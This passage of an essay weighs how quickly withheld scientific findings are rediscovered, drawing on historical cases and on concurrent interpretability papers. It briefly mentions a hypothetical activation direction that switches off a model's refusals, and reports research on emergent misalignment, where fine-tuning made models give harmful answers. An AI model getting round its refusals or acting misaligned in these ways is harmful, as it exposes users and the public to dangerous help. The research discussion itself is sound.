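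They then read the 80 papers in these pairs that had more than 300 citations. Of these, 34 were independent discoveries whose authors acknowledged the other team, 30 were cases where the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers, and 16 were not simultaneous discoveries. Fewer than half of the most cited candidates were therefore independent. That share may not hold for the thousands of less cited pairs that nobody has checked, so the method helps find independent discoveries but doesn't yet show how often they happen.

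The figures run from 0.02% for patents to 5% for protein structures, a 250-fold difference. Much of that difference probably comes from what each method can detect. None of the counts supports the idea that most findings would soon have been made independently by someone else.

### What happens to a dropped idea

Clancy uses the 2–3% figures to estimate whether anyone would ever publish an idea that its first discoverer dropped. He supposes that a project takes a year and that someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing the same thing in that year, which leaves a 97–98% chance that nobody does. If this stays the same every year, the chance that the idea is still unpublished after 20 years is 54–67% (0.97^20 to 0.98^20). If a project takes two years, the 2–3% chance applies to each two-year period, and the range rises to 74–82%.

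The result depends heavily on the period to which the 2–3% applies. Hagstrom's figure covers a whole project, so Clancy's reading is reasonable. Hill and Stein's 3% covers only the months between deposit and release. A 3% risk over four months is almost 9% over a year, which would leave a 16% chance that the idea stays unpublished for 20 years. If the time between deposit and release were six months, the chance would be 30%. So in structural biology, when a project is dropped, someone else may be much more likely to make the discovery than Clancy's calculation suggests.

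Clancy himself questions the assumption that the rate stays constant. It could rise, as it probably did for Lilienfeld's transistor once materials had improved from those of 1926. It could also fall if a field moves on to other questions.

Either change would matter a lot over 20 years. If the yearly chance starts at 3% and rises by one percentage point each year, the chance that nobody publishes the idea is about 7%. If it starts at 3% and halves every five years, the chance is about 75%. The counts don't show which is more realistic, because they record discoveries made at nearly the same time. Cases in which war or political division cut scientists off from each other are better evidence about the long run.

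He also assumes that all ideas are equally likely to have a second discoverer. Suppose instead that a tenth of ideas are popular, with a 25% chance each year that someone else publishes them, and the rest have a 0.5% chance. The average is still just under 3%. After 20 years, 81% of all ideas would remain unpublished, but other people would have published more than 99% of the popular ones. An average rate that is accurate for a field could therefore be badly wrong for almost every idea in it.

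### Important ideas attract more competitors

There is good evidence that ideas differ in this way. In a companion study, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations a paper on each protein would receive, using only facts known before anyone started work, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted many more teams. The most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

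Other measures show the same pattern. Papers from Hill and Stein's races averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for other papers. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to have lost a race, even after he allowed for how much they had published. Valuable patents are also more likely to be the reason a later application is rejected, though they may attract more copying as well as more reinvention.

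To show how much this could matter, Clancy supposes that an important idea has a 10% chance each year of a second discoverer. He chose that number as an illustration and did not measure it. It reduces the chance that nobody publishes the idea within 20 years to 12%. But 20 years is a very long time for a team deciding whether to publish now, and the same rates look different over shorter periods:

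| Chance each year that someone else publishes | Chance that nobody has after 20 years | Time until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 693 years |
| 2% | 67% | 34 years |
| 3% | 54% | 23 years |
| 10% | 12% | 6.6 years |
| 50% | About one in a million | 1 year |

Even at 10% a year, a second discovery takes more than six years to become more likely than not. Someone who says that others would probably solve a problem within the year is claiming a chance above 50%, more than five times Clancy's figure for important ideas. Some problems may well be that crowded. For example, teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the same new particle on the same day in November 1974. But a problem's importance alone doesn't justify the claim, and a team making it should have some evidence about how many others are working on the problem and how far along they are.

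Evidence of a competitor can be hard to get. Most of the teams that lost the races Hill and Stein studied lost unexpectedly, near the end of their projects. So although researchers overestimate the general risk of having a competitor, they often fail to notice actual competitors. The amount of published work leading up to a result is probably a better guide to the risk than researchers' worry or the absence of rumours.

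A finding is most likely to have other discoverers if people could see its importance in advance. A full solution to superposition would be an example. Hobbhahn and Chan were already discussing what a breakthrough there might lead to in 2023, and anyone who agreed with them had a reason to look for one. Merton thought other scientists would eventually repeat a scientific genius's discoveries, but that it would take many of them. Rediscovery of such a result might therefore be spread across several teams, and a company might piece together a withheld breakthrough from their smaller papers.

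Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only in hindsight. Few people look for them, so if one researcher gives up, the next may not come along for decades. Lemley argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that independent teams invent almost every significant technology at nearly the same time, and that the few exceptions often come from an accident or an experimental error.

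Potter has some evidence against Clancy's worry. His list includes inventions that people recognised as important only later, such as electrical induction, and the share of inventions with rivals was still high. He calls this evidence weak because he did not compare those inventions with the rest of the list. The list also cannot include important ideas that everyone missed.

How a team came to an interpretability finding helps show how close other teams are to it. Others may be close if the team solved a problem that researchers had publicly named as important, but they probably aren't if it noticed something odd while studying another question. Findings that unexpectedly improve capabilities are more likely to be noticed by accident like this, and publishing one could give companies the result years before they would have found it themselves. The team has to use what people were saying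 before the discovery to judge how close others were, because almost any useful result seems obvious once it has been explained.

### Fields that post preprints

Structural biology is a poor model for interpretability, partly because its results take longer to become public. Hill and Stein surveyed structural biologists, and 80% said they rarely or never circulate a paper before a journal publishes it. A finished result can therefore stay hidden from competitors for months, which gives them time to finish the same work. In machine learning, a team can post a preprint within days.

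A shorter wait before results are shared makes repeated discoveries look rarer, even if the rediscovery rate is the same. Suppose other teams complete the same work at a rate of one a year. The chance that at least one finishes is 28% during a four-month wait and 2% during a one-week wait. Someone who counted finished duplicates would conclude that the field with preprints had far fewer repeated discoveries, when its researchers had only learned of each other's results sooner.

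Duplication is also harder to see because teams change their projects after a competitor publishes first. Hill and Stein looked separately at teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a competitor published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that were scooped later in the process. They tended to add more structures, write more about what the protein does, and use the winner's structure in their own work. Their papers look like follow-ups to the winner's, although the teams had been working toward the same result before they read it. Preprints probably lead more competitors to write follow-ups, because they reach people earlier in their projects.

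Shorter projects would raise the yearly rate. If a project takes three months instead of a year and still carries Hagstrom's 2.5% risk, the chance of a second discovery is almost 10% a year. It is unclear whether the risk per project would stay the same. A field with quick and cheap experiments may have more teams trying each idea, or it may have so many ideas to try that teams seldom overlap.

Repeated findings are also harder to recognise in interpretability than in work on protein structures, because a protein has essentially one correct structure. Hill and Stein contrast this with economics, where two papers may both be about how a minimum wage affects employment but differ so much in methods and settings that neither replaces the other. Different teams can find exactly the same part of an open model that performs a particular task, so a result of that kind is more like a protein structure.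 A new method for finding features is more like the economics papers, and a count of identical discoveries would miss a different method that worked just as well.

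## What happened when knowledge was withheld or cut off

Counts of simultaneous discovery cover only the short period before the first discovery becomes known. Measuring longer delays before rediscovery requires cases where someone kept a finding secret, or where a war or a government kept two groups of researchers apart for years.

### The split in science after 1914

The First World War cut Allied scientists off from those in Germany and the other Central Powers. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studied the effects using papers from 160 leading journals. Before the war, a German journal of analytical chemistry reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from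 1915 to 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies, and the boycott did not officially end until 1926.

Scientists soon cited far fewer recent papers from the other side. Iaria and colleagues report an 85% drop relative to citations of research from the author's own country, but those citations rose at the same time. Their estimates imply that the other side's share of citations fell by roughly half. Scientists apparently didn't know about the new papers. They kept citing the enemy's prewar work, so hostility was probably not the main reason for the drop.

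Papers from the two sides became less similar. If each side had gone on to make the discoveries it could no longer read about, their papers should have stayed about as similar as before. Iaria and colleagues compared titles using a method that recognises related words, and found that similarity to papers from the other side fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to similarity to papers from home. Similarity between countries on the same side did not clearly change, and papers from neutral countries did not diverge in this way. Leaving out chemistry, the field most involved in weapons, made little difference. But titles show a paper's topic and not its results, so the two sides could still have made some of the same important discoveries while their ordinary work diverged.

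Changes in how much scientists published are better evidence that replacements were slow to arrive. American biochemists had relied heavily on German research, while American biologists had relied more on domestic research. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Across all fields, scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3%. Important discoveries attract the most competitors, so the top 1% should have been the easiest to replace. Perhaps they were, and even a short wait for them reduced output.

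The journals did arrive eventually, so Iaria and colleagues mostly measured the effect of a delay, together with the loss of conferences and personal contact. At Harvard, German journals arrived between about three months and a year and a half late. People who say that someone else would solve a problem within the year have a similar delay in mind, and here the delay seems to have mattered.

### Soviet and American mathematics

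Soviet and American mathematicians worked apart for much longer. From 1936 Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Russian and in Soviet journals, and the authorities opened their letters from abroad. By the late 1980s the two countries' work had diverged widely, according to Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*. Americans published about three times as many mathematics papers overall, but for every American paper on integral equations, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4. For every American paper on statistics, they published only 0.06.

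Some gaps between Soviet and American mathematics lasted for decades. In the 1950s John Milnor and Raoul Bott developed key ideas in the topology of manifolds, spaces that look flat at close range, and their students built a large body of research on them. According to Borjas and Doran, Soviet mathematicians never replicated it, because nobody there happened to start a similar school. In the other direction, Persi Diaconis of Harvard told the *New York Times* in 1990 that he had been stuck on one problem for 20 years, though he had asked everyone in America who might know the solution. Then he met a Soviet visitor whose colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems.

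It is hard to estimate a rediscovery rate from the Soviet case. Soviet mathematicians avoided statistics at least partly because it was politically dangerous, and a lack of money for equipment held back their work in computer science, so the missing results in those fields may have been easy to find for anyone free to look.

The isolation was also incomplete. American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, but many Americans didn't read the translations. In January 1962 NASA announced that its satellite Explorer XII had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and English translations had reported it in 1960 and 1961. The second discovery came about two years after the first, and the translations published in between didn't prevent the duplication, because publishing a finding gives a head start only to people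 who see the paper.

After 1990, the share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Even for papers written before the Soviet Union collapsed, the share was 40% above the earlier trend. Either these papers contained useful results that Americans did not have, or Americans had started citing people they now knew.

But the new knowledge had no obvious effect on the total amount of mathematics produced. Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet research published less than before, and Soviet emigrants made up the difference. Clancy suggests that Americans may have already learned of the most important Soviet ideas or found them independently. Competition for jobs and journal pages could also have hidden a real benefit. As a better test, he proposes taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never left the country and checking how many had an American counterpart.

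### Inventions under secrecy orders

A team that withholds a finding hides one result while everyone else goes on sharing theirs. The United States Patent Office created loosely similar cases during the Second World War when it ordered more than 11,000 patent applicants, about one in 25, to keep their inventions secret. The inventions included radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. The office had lifted nearly all the orders by the end of November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained, and these mostly concerned nuclear energy.

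Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied new technical words in the titles of wartime patents. Nearly 100 of the 1,143 new word stems first appeared in secret patents. Until 1945, other patents and books used these words no more often than they used new words from ordinary patents. Then their use jumped, and in patents it stayed higher until at least 1955. If other inventors had reached and published the same ideas during the war, the words would probably have spread sooner.

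This evidence could miss rediscoveries in two ways. Someone who reinvented a device may have given it a different name. More seriously, a second inventor who applied for a patent on the same device would probably have received a secrecy order too, so the policy would have hidden the rediscovery along with the original. Gross therefore has good evidence that the secrecy worked, but much weaker evidence about how many people had the same idea.

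Gross also compared patents by how long they had stayed secret. An invention filed in 1940 could be secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 was secret for less than a year. He allowed for differences between fields and filing years by comparing each group with non-secret patents. Among applicants outside the government's war research programme, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The extra citations came from inventions filed three to four years afterwards, and then the difference faded. Long secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-up inventions without permanently suppressing the ideas.

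Contractors in the war research programme showed no such effect. This may be because they could get permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. If so, it supports the idea that a team can avoid much of the harm of secrecy by sharing a finding privately with the people who need it.

### How much duplication publication prevents

A change in US patent law lets researchers estimate how many repeated inventions publication prevents. The US Patent Office used to keep applications secret until it granted them. From 29 November 2000, it published new applications 18 months after filing unless the applicant opted out. In *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020) counted how often examiners rejected later claims as obvious or not new because of an earlier patent.

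Patents filed in the month after the change to early publication blocked fewer later claims than patents filed in the month before. Lück and colleagues also used two other methods, and the reduction across all three ranged from 2.9% to 14.3%. They found no significant change for applicants who had opted out of early publication, which makes it more likely that publication caused the reduction.

At most, then, earlier publication removed about one overlap in seven. If counts of repeated discovery miss the same share, an observed rate of 3% would rise only to 3.5%. However, the change in the law only brought publication forward, so it is poor evidence about how many people would eventually repeat an invention that stayed secret for good. Clancy notes that many of the inventors in the remaining overlaps could have found the earlier work by searching the patent records.

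### Public-key cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, worked out its main ideas between 1970 and 1974, and the agency kept them secret until 1997. Meanwhile, American academics, unaware of the British work, found and published the same ideas.

| Idea | In secret at GCHQ | In the open | Gap |
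|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key is possible | James Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| A practical method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| A way for two people to agree on a key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

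Few cases show so directly how long it takes others to rediscover a withheld finding. Cocks found his method at GCHQ almost four years after Ellis had the idea, while Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, working in the open, found the same method within about a year of Diffie and Hellman publishing the problem. This shows that one publication can bring the next discovery much closer. Cocks's lead over public research depended mainly on when someone would publish the right question.

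This case probably makes secrecy look less effective than it usually is. People know about GCHQ's work because the ideas became famous after others had rediscovered them. A secret finding that nobody has rediscovered is probably still secret, so historians cannot count it when they estimate how well secrecy works.

### Software vulnerabilities and the chance of a second finder

The US government considers the chance of rediscovery when it decides whether to disclose a software vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use to break in. An agency that finds one can tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for intelligence and police work. Officials decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. Among other factors, they must consider how likely hostile actors are to discover the flaw or otherwise learn of it.

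A high chance of rediscovery counts in favour of disclosure here, because keeping a flaw secret leaves the public exposed to anyone else who finds it, while telling the maker lets it release a patch. How strong this argument is depends on the actual rate of rediscovery, and two studies from 2017 give very different estimates.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* is a RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of about 200 software flaws and the tools for exploiting them, which a private group had collected over 14 years without telling the software's makers. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a given year, and that a flaw and its exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. A steady rate of 5.7% a year would give an average of about 17 years, so the two estimates do not fit a single constant rate, and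 neither should be taken as precise.

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a higher figure in *Taking Stock*. They examined more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including Chrome, Firefox and Android. They estimated that at least two people independently found 15–20% of these flaws within a year. For Android, the share reached 20% within 90 days.

The studies counted different things. Herr and his colleagues used flaws reported to software makers, often in the hope of a reward. Many of the people reporting them were searching the same popular products with similar automated tools, so they were likely to find the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart's RAND study used flaws found by skilled specialists who wanted to keep them secret, and these were probably harder to find. It also counted only rediscoveries that became public, so it missed any that were kept secret, for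 example by a foreign intelligence service. Both studies predate AI systems that are good at searching code for flaws, so rediscovery rates are probably higher now.

The case for disclosure is much stronger under the higher estimate. At a constant 5.7% a year, it takes about 12 years before a flaw is more likely than not to have a second finder, compared with three or four years at 15–20%. Ablon and Bogart, working from the lower estimate, thought that disclosing a flaw might give the public only modest protection, since others would seldom have found it.

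### Applying this to interpretability

If an interpretability team withholds a finding, other researchers still read the same papers and can use many of the same open models, so the field is not divided as science was after 1914. Those researchers are therefore less likely to drift away from the finding than Soviet mathematicians were to drift away from American mathematics. GCHQ and the vulnerability stockpiles are closer comparisons, because in both cases a small group kept something back while a larger community went on sharing its work. Interpretability researchers can run experiments much faster than the cryptographers of the 1970s could develop a new system, so gaps of two to six years are probably too long for most findings. Those gaps are still a reason not to assume that secrecy could gain a team at most a few months.

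The vulnerability estimates apply best to findings about a particular open model, because other teams can study the model just as they can search the same software. But RAND's figure is appropriate only if the team wants to know when a finding would become public. If the team is worried that a company will make the same finding and use it without publishing, it needs an estimate that includes private rediscoveries, and nobody has a good one even for software.

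The argument for disclosing software flaws applies less well to interpretability findings, because it depends on the patch. Suppose attackers have a 20% chance of finding a flaw within a year. If the government tells the maker, and users install the patch in time, the flaw becomes nearly useless to attackers. If the government stays silent, the 20% risk remains. Now suppose a company has a 20% chance of discovering a way to train stronger models with less computing power. If an interpretability team publishes the method, the company can use it at once, and no patch can prevent that.

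Some interpretability findings resemble vulnerabilities. For example, a team might find a direction in a model's activations that switches off its refusal to help with dangerous requests. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it could retrain it, so warning the developer before publishing would make sense. But the developer could not repair copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

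The government's process also requires officials to reconsider each undisclosed flaw every year. An interpretability team could do the same with a withheld finding, and publish it once other groups seem close to it or safety researchers have a clear use for it. A year's delay would still hold back safety researchers who need the finding in the meantime, but the team can reverse its decision.

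## Interpretability results found by more than one team

Several pairs of interpretability papers have reported nearly the same result within weeks of each other. Such pairs can suggest that keeping a result secret would achieve little, but only if the two teams worked independently. The field has no case as clear as GCHQ's, where one group kept a result secret and others later found it.

### Sparse autoencoders in the autumn of 2023

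The best-documented pair of findings concerns neurons that respond to unrelated things. In a small language model at Anthropic, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers could therefore learn very little about what the model was doing from seeing that this neuron was active. A likely cause is superposition, which works because most features are inactive at any moment and rarely interfere with each other.

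Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to separate the features again. Their sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations x and computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b).

Training sets the numbers in M and b, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations as x̂ = Mᵀc, adding up the rows of M in the amounts that c specifies. Training minimises

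‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁.

The squared term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The term with α adds up the entries of c, so it penalises using many features at once. After training, each row of M is a candidate feature, and many correspond to something a person can recognise.

Cunningham's team published in September 2023, using two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To score a feature, they had GPT-4 describe it from a few passages where it was active, and then had GPT-3.5 predict from the description how active it would be elsewhere. The features scored higher than those from older methods in the early layers, but barely higher in the last layer. One feature was active only on apostrophes, and switching it off made the model less likely to write the "s" that often follows. The features also missed some information. When the researchers replaced one layer's activations in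 Pythia-70M with versions rebuilt from the features, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

About three weeks later, on 4 October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained sparse autoencoders on a model with a single layer of 512 neurons and extracted between 512 and 131,072 features. One was for Arabic text, and holding it at a high value made the model write in Arabic.

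Robert Huben, a member of Cunningham's team, compared the two projects in *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours*. These were the main differences:

| | Cunningham's team | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model | The residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output | The MLP layer, a block of neurons inside a layer |
| Language model | Pythia models with 6 and 24 layers | A model with one layer |
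| Training data for the autoencoder | 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) | 8 billion tokens |
| Reading and rebuilding activations | The same matrix for both | A separate matrix for each |
| Features that stopped activating | Left alone | Reset during training |

Cunningham's paper gives a range of 5 to 50 million training examples, so Anthropic used at least 160 times as many.

Cunningham's team had trouble using sparse autoencoders on MLP layers, because so many features never activated that the working ones could be fewer than the neurons. Anthropic got good results on MLP layers by using more data and regularly resetting inactive features. If Anthropic had withheld its paper, other researchers could still have used the method on the residual stream, but nobody knows how long they would have waited for a version that worked well on MLP layers.

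### The earlier report behind both papers

Huben wrote that both teams had followed the lead of Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, though he didn't know how directly their work had influenced Anthropic. In December 2022, the three published an interim report from Conjecture, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They had generated artificial activations from known features and were slightly surprised that a simple sparse autoencoder recovered those features. Results from a small language model were harder to interpret. Conjecture had a strict secrecy policy, but the three released this unfinished work quickly so that others could build on it.

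Anthropic's publications show that it knew the report well. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Anthropic's researchers thanked Sharkey's team for helpful comments. They listed concerns about standard dictionary learning that favoured the sparse autoencoder Sharkey's team had used, but they found the autoencoder fragile and had not yet settled on it. In October, Bricken and colleagues wrote that Sharkey's team deserved credit for focusing on the approach while Anthropic was exploring it as one of several.

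Anthropic had influenced Conjecture first. The interim report was a response to Anthropic's work on superposition, including *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which had already suggested sparse coding as a way to find the hidden features. Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper, commented on the interim report. Sharkey co-authored Cunningham's paper, and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic gave feedback on a draft. Huben believed that both teams were pleasantly surprised to learn of each other's work, so they probably ran their projects separately, even though they had not arrived at the idea independently.

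The interim report is therefore a common ancestor, an earlier publication that two apparently independent discoveries both drew on. When two discoveries share a common ancestor, the gap between them is a poor measure of how long the idea would have taken to appear without that ancestor. Suppose Conjecture had kept its report private and the next team to think of the method had published it two years later. If everything else had followed at the same pace, the two papers would have come out in the autumn of 2025 instead of 2023, still three weeks apart. The gap depends on how fast the two teams worked after they had the idea, so it would be the same however late the idea arrived.

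The three-week gap does matter for the narrower decision of whether to publish the Cunningham team's paper in September 2023. By then the interim report was public and Anthropic had nearly finished its own work. If the team had withheld its paper, most readers would have waited only about three weeks for the main result. In practice they would have lost even less, because the team had been posting its progress online for months.

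Conjecture's lead time in December 2022 was probably much longer. Anthropic was already considering dictionary learning and might have settled on sparse autoencoders without help. But even with the interim report available, Anthropic took ten months to publish its own paper. Cunningham's project grew out of attempts to replicate the report and might not have existed otherwise. Without the report, the finding would probably have been delayed by several months, and possibly by a year or more.

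A commenter on Huben's post drew a stronger conclusion from the two papers, calling this a period of multiple discovery in which "no one team is critical", so that slowing the research would require stopping every team. That fairly describes the last step, but two groups finishing together in 2023 is no evidence that anyone was ready to replace Conjecture in 2022 or Anthropic before that.

### Adding a vector to change a model's behaviour

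Two other teams showed in 2023 that researchers could steer a language model by adding a vector to its activations, without retraining it. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) called their method activation addition. They got the vector from the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", much as Anthropic later did for persona vectors. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's outputs that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

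Kenneth Li and colleagues developed *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) to make models more truthful. They used questions with correct and incorrect answers to find a direction associated with true statements, then shifted the model's activations along it. They adjusted only certain attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one word to another, and trained simple classifiers to choose them. Their method needs dozens of examples, more than activation addition, which can work with only two prompts.

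Turner and colleagues wrote that Li's team had developed its method independently, and the dates are consistent with this. Turner's work was public by 24 May 2023, when Anthropic recommended it in an update. Li's paper followed in June, probably too soon for Li's team to have read Turner's work and then carried out a whole project. Turner's paper is dated August, so the paper dates alone would wrongly suggest that Li's team was first to make its work public. Conference dates can mislead in the same way. The conference version of the sparse autoencoder paper by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) appeared after Anthropic's paper, although the preprint came first.

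Both methods also built on earlier work. As early as 2016, researchers working on images had added a vector to make faces smile. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues used a classifier to push a model's activations towards a chosen attribute. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors for particular sentences, but had to run an optimisation for each one. Both 2023 teams instead calculated the vector directly from examples. With so much of the work already published, it isn't surprising that two teams took this step at about the same time.

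### Two accounts of learning from examples

Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model will answer "Yellow". It infers the task from the examples, which is called in-context learning. In October 2023, two papers published within days of each other reported that a model can store such a task in a single vector.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry the task shown by the examples in a prompt. They gave a model examples with shuffled answers, which made the task impossible to infer. Then they restored one head's normal output at a time and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered. In GPT-J, an open model, they summed the average outputs of the ten most important heads and called the result a function vector. When they added this vector as the model processed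 prompts without examples, accuracy across six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%.

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) used a simpler procedure. They copied the activations at the final arrow of a prompt with examples and pasted them into a run that contained only a new question. The model kept about 80–90% of the accuracy it had with the examples. In another test, they gave a model examples of one task and pasted in activations from a different task. The model mostly performed the task the activations came from, not the one in the examples.

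Todd and colleagues acknowledged that Hendel's team had independently observed "a cousin to function vectors" on different models and tasks. Both teams did, however, use GPT-J and test opposites and capital cities. A reader who had only Hendel's paper would have known that a vector could carry a task, but not which attention heads produced it.

Hendel and colleagues described a third paper, by Merullo and colleagues, as concurrent work, though it had come out five months earlier, in May. This shows how loosely researchers use "concurrent". The distinction between the two October papers has since faded, and *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) uses "function vector" for the findings of both.

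Both teams relied on the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3 and made in-context learning well known, on Anthropic's 2022 work on induction heads, and on an earlier technique for reading a model's activations as words. They also needed open models because they had to read and change activations. GPT-J's release in 2021 may have contributed as much as any theoretical paper to the two discoveries coming so close together.

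Three papers from late 2022 looked at how in-context learning might work mathematically. They compared it with gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Suppose a prompt contains example inputs x₁, …, xₙ with answers y₁, …, yₙ, followed by a new input x. If the weights start at zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error sets them to

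w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ,

where η is the size of the step. The prediction for the new input is then

w · x = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x).

The prediction adds up the examples' answers, counting each in proportion to how well its input matches the new one. A simplified attention layer can calculate this sum exactly, so a model could in effect take a training step while reading the prompt, without changing its weights.

Akyürek and colleagues published *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* in November 2022. Von Oswald and colleagues' *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* and Dai and colleagues' *Why can GPT learn in-context?* followed in December. Akyürek's and von Oswald's teams trained small transformers on linear regression, while Dai's team looked for signs of gradient descent in full language models doing classification. Garg and colleagues had shown in August 2022 that a transformer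 could learn to do regression from examples in its prompt. Their result gave the later teams a small, well-defined system to explain, which probably accounts for much of why the three papers appeared so close together.

### Repeated discoveries in 2025

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The obvious next question for interpretability researchers was what had changed inside the model.

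Two papers on emergent misalignment came out within a week of each other in June. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues, compared activations from aligned and misaligned responses in a version of Qwen, an open model, and found a direction for misalignment. Removing it greatly reduced the harmful behaviour. Removing the same direction also reduced the behaviour in other versions that had become misaligned after training on different data. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used sparse autoencoders to compare GPT-4o before and after training, and found several features for misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" feature that had the strongest effect on the behaviour.

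Anthropic's work on persona vectors followed about six weeks later. It covered traits such as malice and flattery, and found that unwanted personality changes during training appeared as shifts along the matching vectors. The researchers could have read both June papers before they finished, and one of them, Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI, had also co-written Betley's paper. The dates alone don't show how much of the work they had done by June.

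If Soligo's team had withheld its paper, the general finding would still have been public within days. But OpenAI had studied a model whose weights outsiders could not download, so an academic who wanted to examine the direction would have had to find it again in an open model, which would have taken longer. As with Diffie and Hellman's work in cryptography, publishing the question probably saved the most time, and Betley's paper did that nearly four months before the first answer appeared.

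Another pair of papers appeared in December 2025. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce pursued the same aim in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, but their system first compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and a second model answers questions using only that list. People can inspect this list, and the oracles have no equivalent.

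Both projects had a clear predecessor in LatentQA, a 2024 method that also trained a model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen's team set out to make LatentQA more general. Jacob Steinhardt, who helped invent LatentQA, co-wrote *Predictive Concept Decoders*. The two systems are better evidence of how many ways a published idea could be developed than of how soon someone else would have had the idea.

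Here are all the cases together:

| Finding | Papers | Common ancestor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders find readable features | Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023; Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, December 2022; Anthropic's work on superposition, September 2022 | About three weeks |
| Adding a vector steers a model | Turner and colleagues, public by May 2023; *Inference-Time Intervention*, June 2023 | Work on steering from 2020 and 2022 | A few weeks |
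| One vector can carry a task | Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues, October 2023 | Work on in-context learning and induction heads; open models | Days (five months from Merullo's paper) |
| In-context learning resembles gradient descent | Akyürek and colleagues, November 2022; von Oswald and colleagues and Dai and colleagues, December 2022 | Garg and colleagues, August 2022 | Under a month |
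| Internal directions control emergent misalignment | Soligo and colleagues and OpenAI, June 2025; Anthropic, about August 2025 | Betley and colleagues, February 2025 | Under a week, then about six weeks |
| Models can learn to describe activations | Karvonen and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, December 2025 | LatentQA, 2024 | Same month |

The papers in each of the six rows build on shared earlier work. In three rows, the most recent shared work appeared less than a year before the first paper, as one would expect if a new question or method had prompted several teams to start work at once. Because the teams had this earlier work, none of the cases shows how long a field would take to reach a result if the work it started from had been withheld.

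### Findings that only one team made

Two papers that report the same finding can still contain other results that nobody else reported. For example, Bricken and colleagues explained why they had stopped trying to train models without superposition. They had forced a model to use only one neuron at a time, which rules out superposition, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

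Training can favour a neuron with two meanings over a neuron with one. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and must predict which of four equally likely words comes next. If the neuron turns on only for word A, the model predicts A perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss, the penalty that training reduces, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

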